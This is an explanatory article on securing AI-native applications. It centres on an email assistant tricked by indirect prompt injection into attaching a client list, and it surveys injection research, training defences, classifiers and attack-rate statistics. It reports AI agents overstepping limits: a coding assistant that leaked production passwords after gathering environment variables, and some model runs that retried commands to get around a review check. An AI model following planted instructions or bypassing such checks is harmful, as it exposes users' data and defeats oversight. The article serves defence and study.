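# Securing AI-native applications, AI-generated content and data during AI computation

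## What an AI-native application is and what needs protecting

An AI-native application is software that uses an AI model to perform its main function, so it would not work without the model. ChatGPT is a clear example. A mail program with a button for suggesting replies is not AI-native, because it would still send and receive mail without the button. Engineers call such software AI-enabled.

The term "AI-native" is new, and people use it loosely. In *A Grey Literature Review of AI-Native Applications*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted the definitions in 106 practitioner sources (company reports, blog posts and the documentation of open-source projects). Twenty-three sources defined these applications mainly by the central place of AI in their design, and one of these added that the system "could not exist without it". Nine named generative models as an essential element, and five named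 an architecture of agents. The telecommunications company Ericsson uses a looser definition that includes systems where learned mechanisms merely supplement fixed rules. The strict definition, under which the system could not exist without AI, is more useful for security because it identifies software whose owner cannot switch off a misbehaving model without also switching off the product.

In most of these applications, the model is a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue any text it receives. The model's behavior, the data that passes through it, and the credibility of its output all need protection. One case shows how each can fail.

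### An email assistant at work

Suppose that Maria, who runs the office of a small building firm, asks her AI email assistant to summarise the messages that came in overnight and draft any replies that are due. Such assistants exist, and Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, warns readers who connect Anthropic's model Claude to their email not to let it send anything without their approval. Maria takes this precaution by allowing her assistant only to write drafts.

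One of the overnight messages is from a stranger and looks like an enquiry about a kitchen extension. In a paragraph too faint for Maria to notice, the stranger also asks the assistant to attach the firm's client list to the reply.

The application begins by fetching the forty newest messages from the mail server. Engineers call this step retrieval. A language model can use only what it learned in training and the text that arrives with the request, so the application must look up anything else and supply it. Some of the dangers here are old. A thief with Maria's password, or a dishonest employee of the company that hosts her mail, could copy the stored messages, and anyone can put a false name on an email. But the stranger needs only Maria's address, not her password, to add text to the model's input.

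Next the application assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. The context starts with the developer's standing instructions (be brief, never send without approval), followed by Maria's request and then the forty messages, including the stranger's. Markers show where each part begins. Anyone who can edit the standing instructions, whether an employee of the developer or an intruder on its systems, can change how the assistant behaves for every customer at once. Software then splits the context into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. Forty emails might come to 10,000 tokens.

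The developer of Maria's assistant doesn't run its own model but buys access through a reseller, a company that offers models from several providers through one account and forwards each request. Encryption protects the text on its way to the reseller and from there to the provider, but the reseller's server normally decrypts the request in between. A company Maria has never heard of therefore briefly holds her inbox in readable form. A dishonest reseller, or an attacker who has broken into an honest one's systems, could keep a copy, add a sentence to the prompt, change the answer, or send the request to a cheaper model than the one the developer paid for. The answer would not necessarily reveal any of this.

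The provider's processors run the model on the tokens, a process called inference. The model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To handle this dependence, every layer of the network computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The model matches later tokens against the key, and the value is what the earlier token contributes when the match is strong. These lists do not change once computed, so the server stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token.

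The cache is large. In a model with 80 layers and eight key-value pairs per token in each layer, where each key and each value is a list of 128 two-byte numbers, one token occupies 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. Maria's 10,000 tokens take up about 3.3 gigabytes. The cache doesn't look like email, but it is unencrypted. In the usual design, a key in the first layer depends only on the token and its position, so someone with both the cache and the model's weights (its learned numbers) could try every token in the vocabulary until one matches. The provider's administrators could take the mail from the machine's memory, as could an intruder or another customer who has broken through the partition between programs on the same machine. An insider could also replace the model with an altered one.

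A language model only produces text. To attach a file or save a draft, it produces a tool call, a short text in an agreed format that contains the name of a function and the details it needs, such as which file to attach. Ordinary program code in the application performs the action and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again. A model that takes several steps towards a goal in this way is an agent. If the model follows the stranger's paragraph, the tool call will name the client list instead of the firm's brochure. The application's code checks that the file exists and that Maria has the right to read it. Both are true, so the call passes these checks without anyone having broken into the system.

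Maria now sees a courteous draft with an attachment. If she approves it without opening the file, the client list leaves the firm. Her summary may also be false, because the same hidden paragraph could have told the model to leave out a rival supplier's offer. The recipient cannot tell from the text whether Maria, her assistant, or an impostor using their own model wrote the reply.

Criminals already send mail of this kind. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. In December, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* on three related methods, together called ReLeak, for stealing data through Microsoft's assistant. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to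 do anything, so even a careful person in Maria's position may have no chance to avoid the attack.

### Prompt injection

The stranger's paragraph is a prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The name dates from 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had published some experiments with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Goodside asked it to translate text into French, but the text contained an order to disregard the request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when Goodside's request warned that the text might contain tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, recognised this as a security hole because developers were already building products by combining their own instructions with whatever a user typed. Within days, people were making a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which replied to any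 mention of remote work, issue threats.

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases that use the command language SQL. If a program pastes a visitor's input straight into a command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name and have the database execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. But one of OpenAI's models already had two such slots, and attacks through the data slot still worked. Four days after the first post, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* to knowing how to prevent SQL injection but not prompt injection. By April 2023, Willison thought the two-slot solution would be extremely difficult,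 perhaps impossible, on the existing architecture.

In these early cases the attacker was also the user and typed the attack into the application, which is called direct prompt injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that an attacker could also leave the text where a model would read it while working for an innocent user. They called this indirect prompt injection, and Maria's case is an example. To test it, they built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models that could search the web, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes. All the material was prepared in advance, and nothing reached a real system. In one test, a planted email led the assistant to look up the user's contacts and send them the planted text, so an attack could spread from one assistant to another like a computer worm. In another, the assistant copied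 part of the attack into its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to consult the notes.

Greshake and colleagues also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat. Instructions on a web page, invisible to the user, steered it even when the chat window would have blocked the same words if the user had typed them. Given a short instruction to be persuasive, Bing Chat persuaded a researcher playing a journalist to reveal a name. The demonstrations were qualitative, so they show that the attacks were possible but not how often they would succeed. In code-completion tools, the planted text was much less effective inside larger programs.

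Why should a model obey a stranger's email at all? Its calculation has the form

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. There is no term in it for who wrote x₇. The markers between the developer's instructions, Maria's request and the stranger's email are themselves just tokens in the series. Providers train their models to give these markers weight, so that the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything that a tool brings in, but this ranking is a habit that the model has acquired. It is not a rule that some other part of the system enforces. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, draws the consequence: prompt injection may never have a complete cure of the kind that parameterised queries gave to SQL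 injection.

Two experiments suggest how weak the habit can be. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as its input, to recognise which marker a piece of text stood under. The training texts were identical under every marker, so the probe could learn only the marker's effect. They then placed real users' messages under the marker for tool output, which is roughly the situation of a command in a stranger's email. In four open models, the probe still gave these messages a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's words. In the second experiment, which made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to give away a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the planted command least like user text and 70% when it rated the command most like user text.

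Ye and colleagues probed models of moderate size (20 to 120 billion weights), and larger ones may separate the roles more clearly. Their results also show that training helps. In their agent test, undisguised injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model. They attribute this to the models having learned to recognise familiar attacks, which is less reassuring than if the models could recognise that text came from an untrusted source.

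Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, studied the question through models' behaviour. They gave 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) contradictory instructions, keeping the wording fixed and varying only each instruction's position and marker. When both instructions were in the same message, the earlier one prevailed in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, it prevailed in 23 to 63%. Surprisingly, in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, a policy at the start of the developer's message prevailed less often than the same words in a message under the user's marker. This was true for every model in every setting, although OpenAI's gpt-oss mostly did follow the developer's line in these tasks. The conflicts were over harmless matters such as the spelling of field names, so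 the figures are not attack success rates. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of the replies that took a side in a two-way conflict contained any hint of the conflict, which bears directly on Maria.

A different model design might supply part of the missing boundary between instructions and data. In an ordinary model, the word "send" enters the calculation as the same list of numbers whether Maria or the stranger wrote it. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the numbers for every token of data, which gives the model a signal of the difference from its first layer onwards, and reports better separation even without special safety training. This goes further than adding a marker, but the model's use of the signal is still learned, whereas a database that receives a parameterised query cannot execute the input.

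A programmer who finds an SQL injection vulnerability can rewrite the faulty line and know that the hole is closed. A model has no such line because its behaviour is spread over billions of weights. Training the model on examples of a failure makes that failure rarer, but the developer can test only a few thousand of an unlimited number of phrasings. David C also distrusts filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that somebody with low privileges tricks into using them. Maria's assistant can open every file in the office. The stranger can open none, but a polite paragraph may be enough to get the assistant to open them.

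### Where encryption stops

Even if the stranger had never written, Maria's mail would still have passed through a reseller and a provider, which is a separate problem with a different cause. Security engineers distinguish between data stored on a disk, data sent over a network, and data in use while a processor computes on it. Encryption protects stored and sent data well, because someone who steals an encrypted disk or intercepts an encrypted connection can't read the data without the key.

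Encryption fails in the third state because it destroys every visible pattern in the data, and computation needs those patterns. To summarise Maria's mail, the processor must multiply the numbers that stand for her words by the model's weights. If it multiplied the encrypted version, the result would be meaningless. So the server decrypts first, and the prompt, the key-value cache and the answer all sit in its memory in usable form. A promise to delete them afterwards covers storage but doesn't protect them during the computation. Two technologies can help: processors with a sealed compartment that can prove which code is running inside it, and special forms of encryption that permit computation but make it much slower. Neither is part of the ordinary encryption that protects a website or a laptop.

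Some traditional software also has to read the data it handles, as a payroll service does when it adds up salaries. But many services don't, because a company can deliver encrypted messages or store encrypted files without reading them. An AI provider, by contrast, must read a letter to summarise it. AI providers also receive more data. Payroll software receives a table of salaries, while an AI assistant sends its provider whatever is in the user's inbox, including private messages from people who never agreed to this.

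### Where an answer came from

A software company can sign its programs with a number that only it could have computed. A customer's machine can use this signature to check who released the program and that nobody has changed it since. The draft on Maria's screen has no signature, and the same text could have come from the model she pays for, a cheaper model, the reseller or a person. Pictures and code produced by a model have the same problem unless somebody has attached a record of their provenance or hidden a watermark in them.

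A signature would prove less about an answer than it does about a program. If the provider signed every answer, Maria could be sure that the reseller had not tampered with it, but the signature would be valid even if the answer was wrong or the model had followed the stranger's instructions.

Companies shop for protection against each of these problems separately. Gartner (2025), an analyst firm whose yearly list of technology trends many IT managers follow, included three relevant entries in its list for 2026: AI security platforms, which are meant to guard against prompt injection, data leakage and rogue agents; confidential computing, which protects data in use; and digital provenance. *These are Gartner's top strategic technology trends for 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the next list includes the identity and access rights of AI agents. The separation is reasonable, because solving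 one problem can leave the others unsolved. Even if confidential computing hid Maria's client list from the reseller and the provider's own staff, the model could still attach the list to a reply to the stranger.

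## The case for established security practice

Apart from the model, Maria's assistant consists of a mail server, stored files, a handful of accounts with passwords and a few thousand lines of code. Engineers have protected such things for decades, and many of them regard an AI application as mostly ordinary software. They think its owner can prevent most harm with six familiar controls: inventory, least privilege, patching, secret management, supply-chain checks and logging.

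Their best argument is that attackers take the easiest way in. A thief who wants the client list doesn't need to deceive a model if the password to the file store is in a public folder. In a post that also advertises its security products, Microsoft notes that most generative AI applications run in the cloud, where a weakness in the model, the application or the underlying servers can let an attacker reach everything else.

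Even AI agents fit an existing security category, the insider threat. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, points out that the standard American definitions of the term depend on access, not intent. An agent that can open a firm's files is therefore an insider, even if it behaves helpfully, and companies already have controls for insiders who are careless or easily fooled.

### The six controls

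An inventory for an AI application lists each model and its exact version, the origin of each model file, and every tool connector (a program that connects a model to an outside service such as a calendar). It also lists the accounts that agents use and the person responsible for each. The accounts are the easiest to miss. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents built inside customer databases and project trackers often run on an employee's own credentials and go undetected by the tools that monitor laptops and logins.

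Least privilege means that each person or program has only the access its job requires. The Korean lawyer Lee (2026), in *Record Unauthorised Withdrawal of 8.4 Trillion Won, Was AI Used?*, applies this to assistants like Maria's by separating permission to look something up from permission to change it, and permission to draft from permission to send. An assistant that summarises documents does not need access to every customer record or permission to write to any address. A database connector can use a read-only account. The server can store the model's files so that the application cannot overwrite them, which prevents an intruder in the application from replacing the model. If an agent has its own account, administrators can revoke its access without locking out an employee.

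Connectors and model servers need patching like any other program. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside data and tools. *Agentic AI Module Added To NHI Training Course*, from the training group NHIMG, describes a flaw in Smithery.ai, a registry that hosts such connectors. A request could name a file outside its permitted folder, which is one of the oldest bugs on the web. The flaw exposed tokens with far too many privileges, enough to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers. A programmer can repair a bug like this without knowing anything about language models. Patching the model itself is harder because the owner has to replace it with another version, which may behave differently anywhere. The owner therefore has to rerun the application's tests before switching.

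Secrets are the passwords, keys and tokens that open accounts. NHIMG counts 24,008 of them in MCP configuration files in the standard's first year, and partly blames official documentation that suggested putting them there. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, records in a local file what a developer has told it not to ask about again. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public code repositories, and another 1,160 in version histories, shared settings and saved chats.

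Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* explains how an agent can leak a key without any attacker. To connect a program to an outside service, the agent reads the project's settings file to find the key's name. This also puts the key itself in the model's context, and it can then end up in a test file or published code. Docker cites an estimate by the firm GitGuardian that AI-assisted code leaks secrets at about twice the rate of public code on GitHub as a whole. Both companies sell remedies, and the estimate counts exposed secrets rather than thefts.

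The usual remedy is a secrets manager, a store that releases a key only when a program needs it. This helps less if the agent then receives the key. In *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), interviewee Vinay Thakker includes credential proxies among the controls for coding agents. A proxy sits between the agent and the service and adds the key to each outgoing request, so the key never enters the model's context.

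Supply-chain checks cover anything an organization gets from outside. Some older model file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the file, while newer ones such as safetensors hold only the weights and a description of them. The owner can use a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents, to check that the file is the one the publisher released. This doesn't detect tampering with the training data, so a model with a hidden fault from its training would still pass.

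Packages of ordinary code need the same suspicion. In 2025, criminals released malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes how the malware used AI agents already installed on victims' computers to search for files likely to contain secrets, such as cloud credentials. The agents made the search more adaptable, but the malware got in as a bad package, and a company that held back the new version until someone had checked it would have been safe.

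Logging matters more for an agent than for most programs because nobody can predict exactly what an agent will do. David C recommends recording the model's full input and output along with its tool calls. Attackers usually need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. Lee cautions that these logs can become a store of personal data and trade secrets, and that they need limits on what they hold, how long they hold it and who may read them.

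Logs also help catch simple mistakes. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports that coding agents exposed over 13,000 internal images on GitHub. Developers at more than 300 organisations had let the agents attach screenshots to their code changes, and the agents put the screenshots where anyone could see them. The organisations' security teams had not noticed. A log of each agent's uploads would have given them a way to find the images.

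### The main frameworks

OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranking of the worst flaws in web applications, also ranks the risks of language-model applications. Prompt injection is first in the 2025 edition. Of the other nine entries, five would be familiar to web developers: leaks of sensitive information, weak supply chains, output that the application passes on unchecked, excessive permissions and uncontrolled resource use. The remaining four (poisoned training data, leaked system prompts, weaknesses in the databases used for retrieval, and misinformation) have more to do with models. OWASP advises developers to treat a model's output as untrusted input and to limit how many tools the model has, what each tool can access, and what the model may do without a person's approval.

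OWASP published its list of security risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The first three are attackers redirecting an agent's goal, misuse of tools, and abuse of identities and privileges. Later entries include poisoned memory and failures that spread from agent to agent. The list also extends the principle of least privilege to "least agency", which means that an agent should have no more autonomy than its task requires.

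The Cyber AI Profile, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as a preliminary draft in December 2025, builds on NIST's older, general Cybersecurity Framework. It goes through the framework's outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of software, and adds what is specific to AI for three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and withstanding attackers who use AI.

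NIST's control overlays are more detailed. An overlay selects controls from the institute's standard catalogue and adjusts them to one kind of system. The plan NIST published in August 2025 has five overlays, for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The catalogue's 2020 edition, published two years before ChatGPT, had entries for all six controls: inventory (CM-8), least privilege (AC-6), patching (SI-2), password and key management (IA-5), supply-chain risk (the SR family) and logging (AU-2).

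MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. It sorts attacks by the attacker's aim at each stage, then by technique, and includes countermeasures and case studies. A security team can use it to check which techniques its defences would stop or at least detect. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers, and nearly all the aims in ATLAS also appear in ATT&CK, from breaking into a system to stealing data. The exceptions are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it.

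All these frameworks treat AI security as an extension of existing practice. Their agreement reflects expert judgement and does not measure how much harm the controls prevent. Incidents are a better guide to that.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea rejects the accusation, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

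*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) relays Binance's account of the attack. In June, an engineer on the team that runs the exchange's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a doctored copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they interviewed a second engineer for a fake job and set an "assignment" containing malware. The engineer downloaded it onto a work computer, whose security software didn't recognise the malware.

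On 20 October, the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet engineers. One was the engineer from June, whose computer held a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. Nine days later, they used the token to deploy a container of their own, and within minutes five wallets sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP. Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The thieves didn't need one, because they could submit withdrawals from inside the system.

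Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the hijacked tool was new. The rest of the attack relied on a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad permission to deploy. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Segal's main advice, also long established, is to run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards, and never on a work computer. Segal also wants companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports a mistake made while job hunting.

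This supports the case for established practice, since a narrower token or a disposable machine could have stopped the attack. It also shows how hard the practice is to keep up. Binance had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks that year and followed textbook practice in June, yet by October a powerful token was on the same engineer's computer. Binance was also too slow to cut off access. AsiaOne reports that it had to devise, during the theft, new procedures for revoking authorisations, and that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Lee recommends preparing a "kill switch" in advance to revoke each AI agent's access.

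It is less clear how the AI tool helped the attackers. If it simply had permission to run commands on colleagues' machines, it was another over-privileged program. If the attackers had to manipulate a model into helping them, the case is less ordinary than Segal suggests. The published accounts fit either explanation, although Binance did rebuild the tool's access controls afterwards.

### The coding agent that leaked passwords

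*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an incident that involved no attacker. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it collected all the variables set on the computer, including live passwords, which it leaked. The assistant later admitted to leaking production passwords and tokens for a personnel system, after repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions.

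A person who can't find a file usually asks somebody. The assistant looked for another way to finish the job, and nothing on the computer prevented it. The fault an engineer can correct is that the assistant could reach live passwords. Passwords are commonly kept in environment variables, the settings a computer passes to the programs it runs, and NHIMG recommends these over configuration files. That advice is sound for a program that reads only the variable it needs, but much weaker for an agent that can list them all, which is a good reason to prefer the proxy.

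### Why SQL injection had a cure

None of the six controls changes the model. They rely heavily on checking what an account may do, and an agent that has followed a stranger's instructions still has a valid account. Schuett (2026) argues in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* that traditional controls are therefore not enough for software that improvises with legitimate credentials. Engineers who know web security tend to see prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection and expect a similar fix, a comparison that David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers dangerous.

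Suppose a website looks up customers by name, using a carelessly written program that puts whatever the visitor types between quotation marks in a database command. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the name ends early, and the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command.

With a parameterised query, the program first sends a command with a gap in it:

SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?

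The database parses this command, and so fixes its operation as a comparison of names, before it puts the visitor's text in the gap. If the text contains SQL, the database doesn't run it but searches for a customer with that text as a name, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee any particular attack.

Other old flaws had the same kind of fix. Some processors, for instance, can tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce the separation. But a language model has no point where it stops reading instructions and starts reading data. David C sees detecting attacks, training models to prefer the developer's instructions and marking the data as attempts to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it.

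A further difficulty is that Maria's assistant has to let the emails influence what it does, whereas a database can treat a name as inert because it only has to compare it. When a customer writes "please send me your brochure", the assistant should draft a reply with the brochure attached. The request for the client list has the same form, so the assistant can't tell the two apart by grammar and must judge what Maria would want.

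David C also fears that as companies build generative AI into most of their applications, they will face a wave of attacks similar to that of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few sites had defences. It took a decade of break-ins to make safe methods the default.

### Containing a part that nobody can repair

A defender of established practice can accept all this and reply that a component nobody can fix can still be contained, and that security has never depended on repairing every part. Hospitals keep old scanners that no longer receive updates, and put them on a separate network. Companies can't ensure that their staff will never be fooled by a convincing phone call, so they require two signatures on large payments.

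David C largely agrees. He advises assuming that an attacker who can get text in front of the model can also use every tool the model has, and asking what the worst result would be. He would then set the limits in ordinary code, which works the same way whatever the model has read. He also recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Lee similarly argues that telling the model to ignore outside instructions is not enough, and that the system itself must restrict which data the model can reach and where it can send that data.

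Under the Willison–Bista rule, Maria's assistant would lose access to the client list as soon as it opened the stranger's email. The hidden paragraph could still deceive the model, but the assistant would have nothing valuable to attach. The rule would also stop the assistant from looking up a regular customer's last invoice while answering that customer's email, which is the kind of help Maria pays for. To allow that, the developer would have to build a finer set of permissions or one of the more elaborate designs for containing a deceived model.

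Containment also would not protect Maria's summary, because an assistant with no tools can still get it wrong. David C advises that if the remaining risk is too great, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

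## The case for making models resist malicious instructions

An email assistant is mainly used to read messages from strangers, so a developer who removed every risky task would have little left to sell. The companies that build the models train them to recognise that instructions in a stranger's message are not requests from the user. They also add filters to catch attacks that get past the trained model.

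A few companies train the models that thousands of applications run on, so training a model to resist malicious instructions protects all the applications that use it, including those whose developers have never heard of prompt injection. If the model can distinguish a customer's question about an invoice from a stranger's request for the client list, it can also safely keep access to both files while it reads their emails, which the Willison–Bista rule would not allow. And a model that ignores the hidden paragraph will mention the rival supplier's offer in Maria's summary, which containment cannot ensure.

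Better judgement also helps in cases with no attacker, such as the coding assistant that leaked passwords because it couldn't find a file. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes tests in simulated workplace software where vague instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes easy. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm such as a data leak or an unauthorised payment in 18.8% of the tests, compared with 3.4% for Astra.

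### Training a ranking of instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) sets out the basic method for teaching a model to rank instructions from the developer first, the user second and tool output third. The method uses two kinds of training example.

In the first kind, the instructions were compatible. The researchers split a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, across different ranks. The correct answer was still a twenty-line poem in Spanish, which taught the model to follow harmless lower-ranked instructions. In the second kind, a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, and the correct answer was what the model would have written had it never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For Maria, that means the draft her assistant would have written without the faint paragraph.

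After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted more attacks, including some types that were not in the training examples. It also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

### Separating instructions from data

A ranking works only if the model can tell which text has which rank, and Ye and colleagues' probes suggest that many models do this poorly. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a fixed format. The application supplies the instruction and the outside data separately. A small program joins them with reserved marker tokens and deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an email cannot fake the start of a new instruction. The researchers then trained a model on examples in this format, including some where the data contained an extra instruction and the correct answer ignored it.

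The deletion step resembles a parameterised query, because ordinary code enforces it. The model's respect for the markers is still a learned habit. *SecAlign*, by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), strengthens the habit by also showing the model what it should not write. For each input x that contains a planted instruction, the training data has two answers: y₊, which follows the real instruction, and y₋, which follows the planted one. Training reduces the quantity

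−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to input x, and π₀ is that probability before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The quantity falls when the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely. StruQ's training only raises the probability of the good answer, which can leave the bad one almost as likely. SecAlign reduced the success rate of the tested attacks to below 10%, even for attacks more sophisticated than those in the training data.

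Both methods suit applications where all legitimate instructions arrive through one channel. They help less when Maria's own instruction is to deal with whatever the emails ask for.

### Training against an automated attacker

Criminals will think of attacks that no researcher put in the training data, so laboratories use one model to attack another. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a method in which an attacking model generates an injection, the target system returns a score for how likely it was to succeed, and the attacking model revises the injection. Google then tests the finished injection on many different conversations, because a real attacker can't see the conversation in which the planted text will appear.

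Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini on automated prompt injection attacks, pairing each with the proper answer to the user's original request. It reports that this lowered the attack success rate with no significant loss on normal tasks. One round isn't enough, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes continuous testing with adaptive attacks, which people or programs adjust to the defence being tested.

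OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained by self-play, a method in which models improve by competing. The attacker earns a reward when an injection works, and the defending model learns to resist it while still finishing the user's task. As the defender improves, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. The method's success is limited by the variety of these attacks, because a defender that keeps facing the same trick learns to resist little else.

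### Filters around the model

A filter is usually a classifier, a smaller or separate model that scores how suspicious each piece of text looks. The application blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A filter can go in three places.

An input classifier checks the stranger's email before the assistant reads it, and can remove the email or raise an alarm. Google prepares its classifiers for new wordings by also training them on artificial variants it generates from known attacks. An output classifier checks the finished draft for problems such as a suspicious link or a list of customers' addresses. A tool-call classifier checks an action before the application performs it. It can compare the action with Maria's request without seeing the stranger's email, so the stranger can't use the email to give the classifier instructions.

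OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a check of the third kind, called Auto-review, in which a second model judges certain commands before they run. When OpenAI tested how its models responded to a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. Training and filtering therefore support each other, because a filter is more useful when the model does not keep trying to get around it.

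Two layers can be much stronger than one. If the model follows 1% of injections and the filter misses 10% of those, only 0.1% get through. But this assumes the two layers fail independently. Wording that disguises an injection well enough to fool the model may fool the filter for the same reason.

### Why the number of attempts matters

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Some testers instead report the share of tasks on which at least one of several attempts worked, which can give a very different figure.

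Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so the stranger can send Maria a new version every morning, or send one version to a hundred firms without caring which one falls for it.

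Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on one type of agent task without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, 79% would have succeeded by the eighth. The difference is probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeed 2% of the time on half of an application's tasks and never on the other half, the average is 1%. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker will have succeeded on about 43% of them, and more attempts cannot raise that above 50%.

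Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker, who may learn from a failed attempt how to write a better one. The formula therefore shows roughly how fast small risks add up, but the actual risk can be higher. Safeguards reduced the figure for Opus 4.6 at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a useful gain but far less than two unrelated layers would give.

### What the laboratories report

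The table gives some of the main published figures for indirect injection in 2026. The OpenAI results come from the Astra system card, except those for GPT-6 Sol, which come from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The Anthropic results come from VentureBeat and from a reading of the company's Fable 5 system card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). Where a company published the share of attacks resisted, the table shows the share that succeeded.

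| Model | Attacks | What the rate counts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average score | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks collected by the testing firm Gray Swan, safeguards on | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
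| A Claude Opus model later than 4.7 | Adaptive attacks in 129 browser environments, before safeguards | Single attempts | 31.5% |

The table omits Google because, as VentureBeat points out, the Gemini 3 model card describes prompt injection as mitigated but gives no rate. The security firm PromptArmor advertises its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on the Carbon version of Gemini 4. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the table shows how things stood between spring and October.

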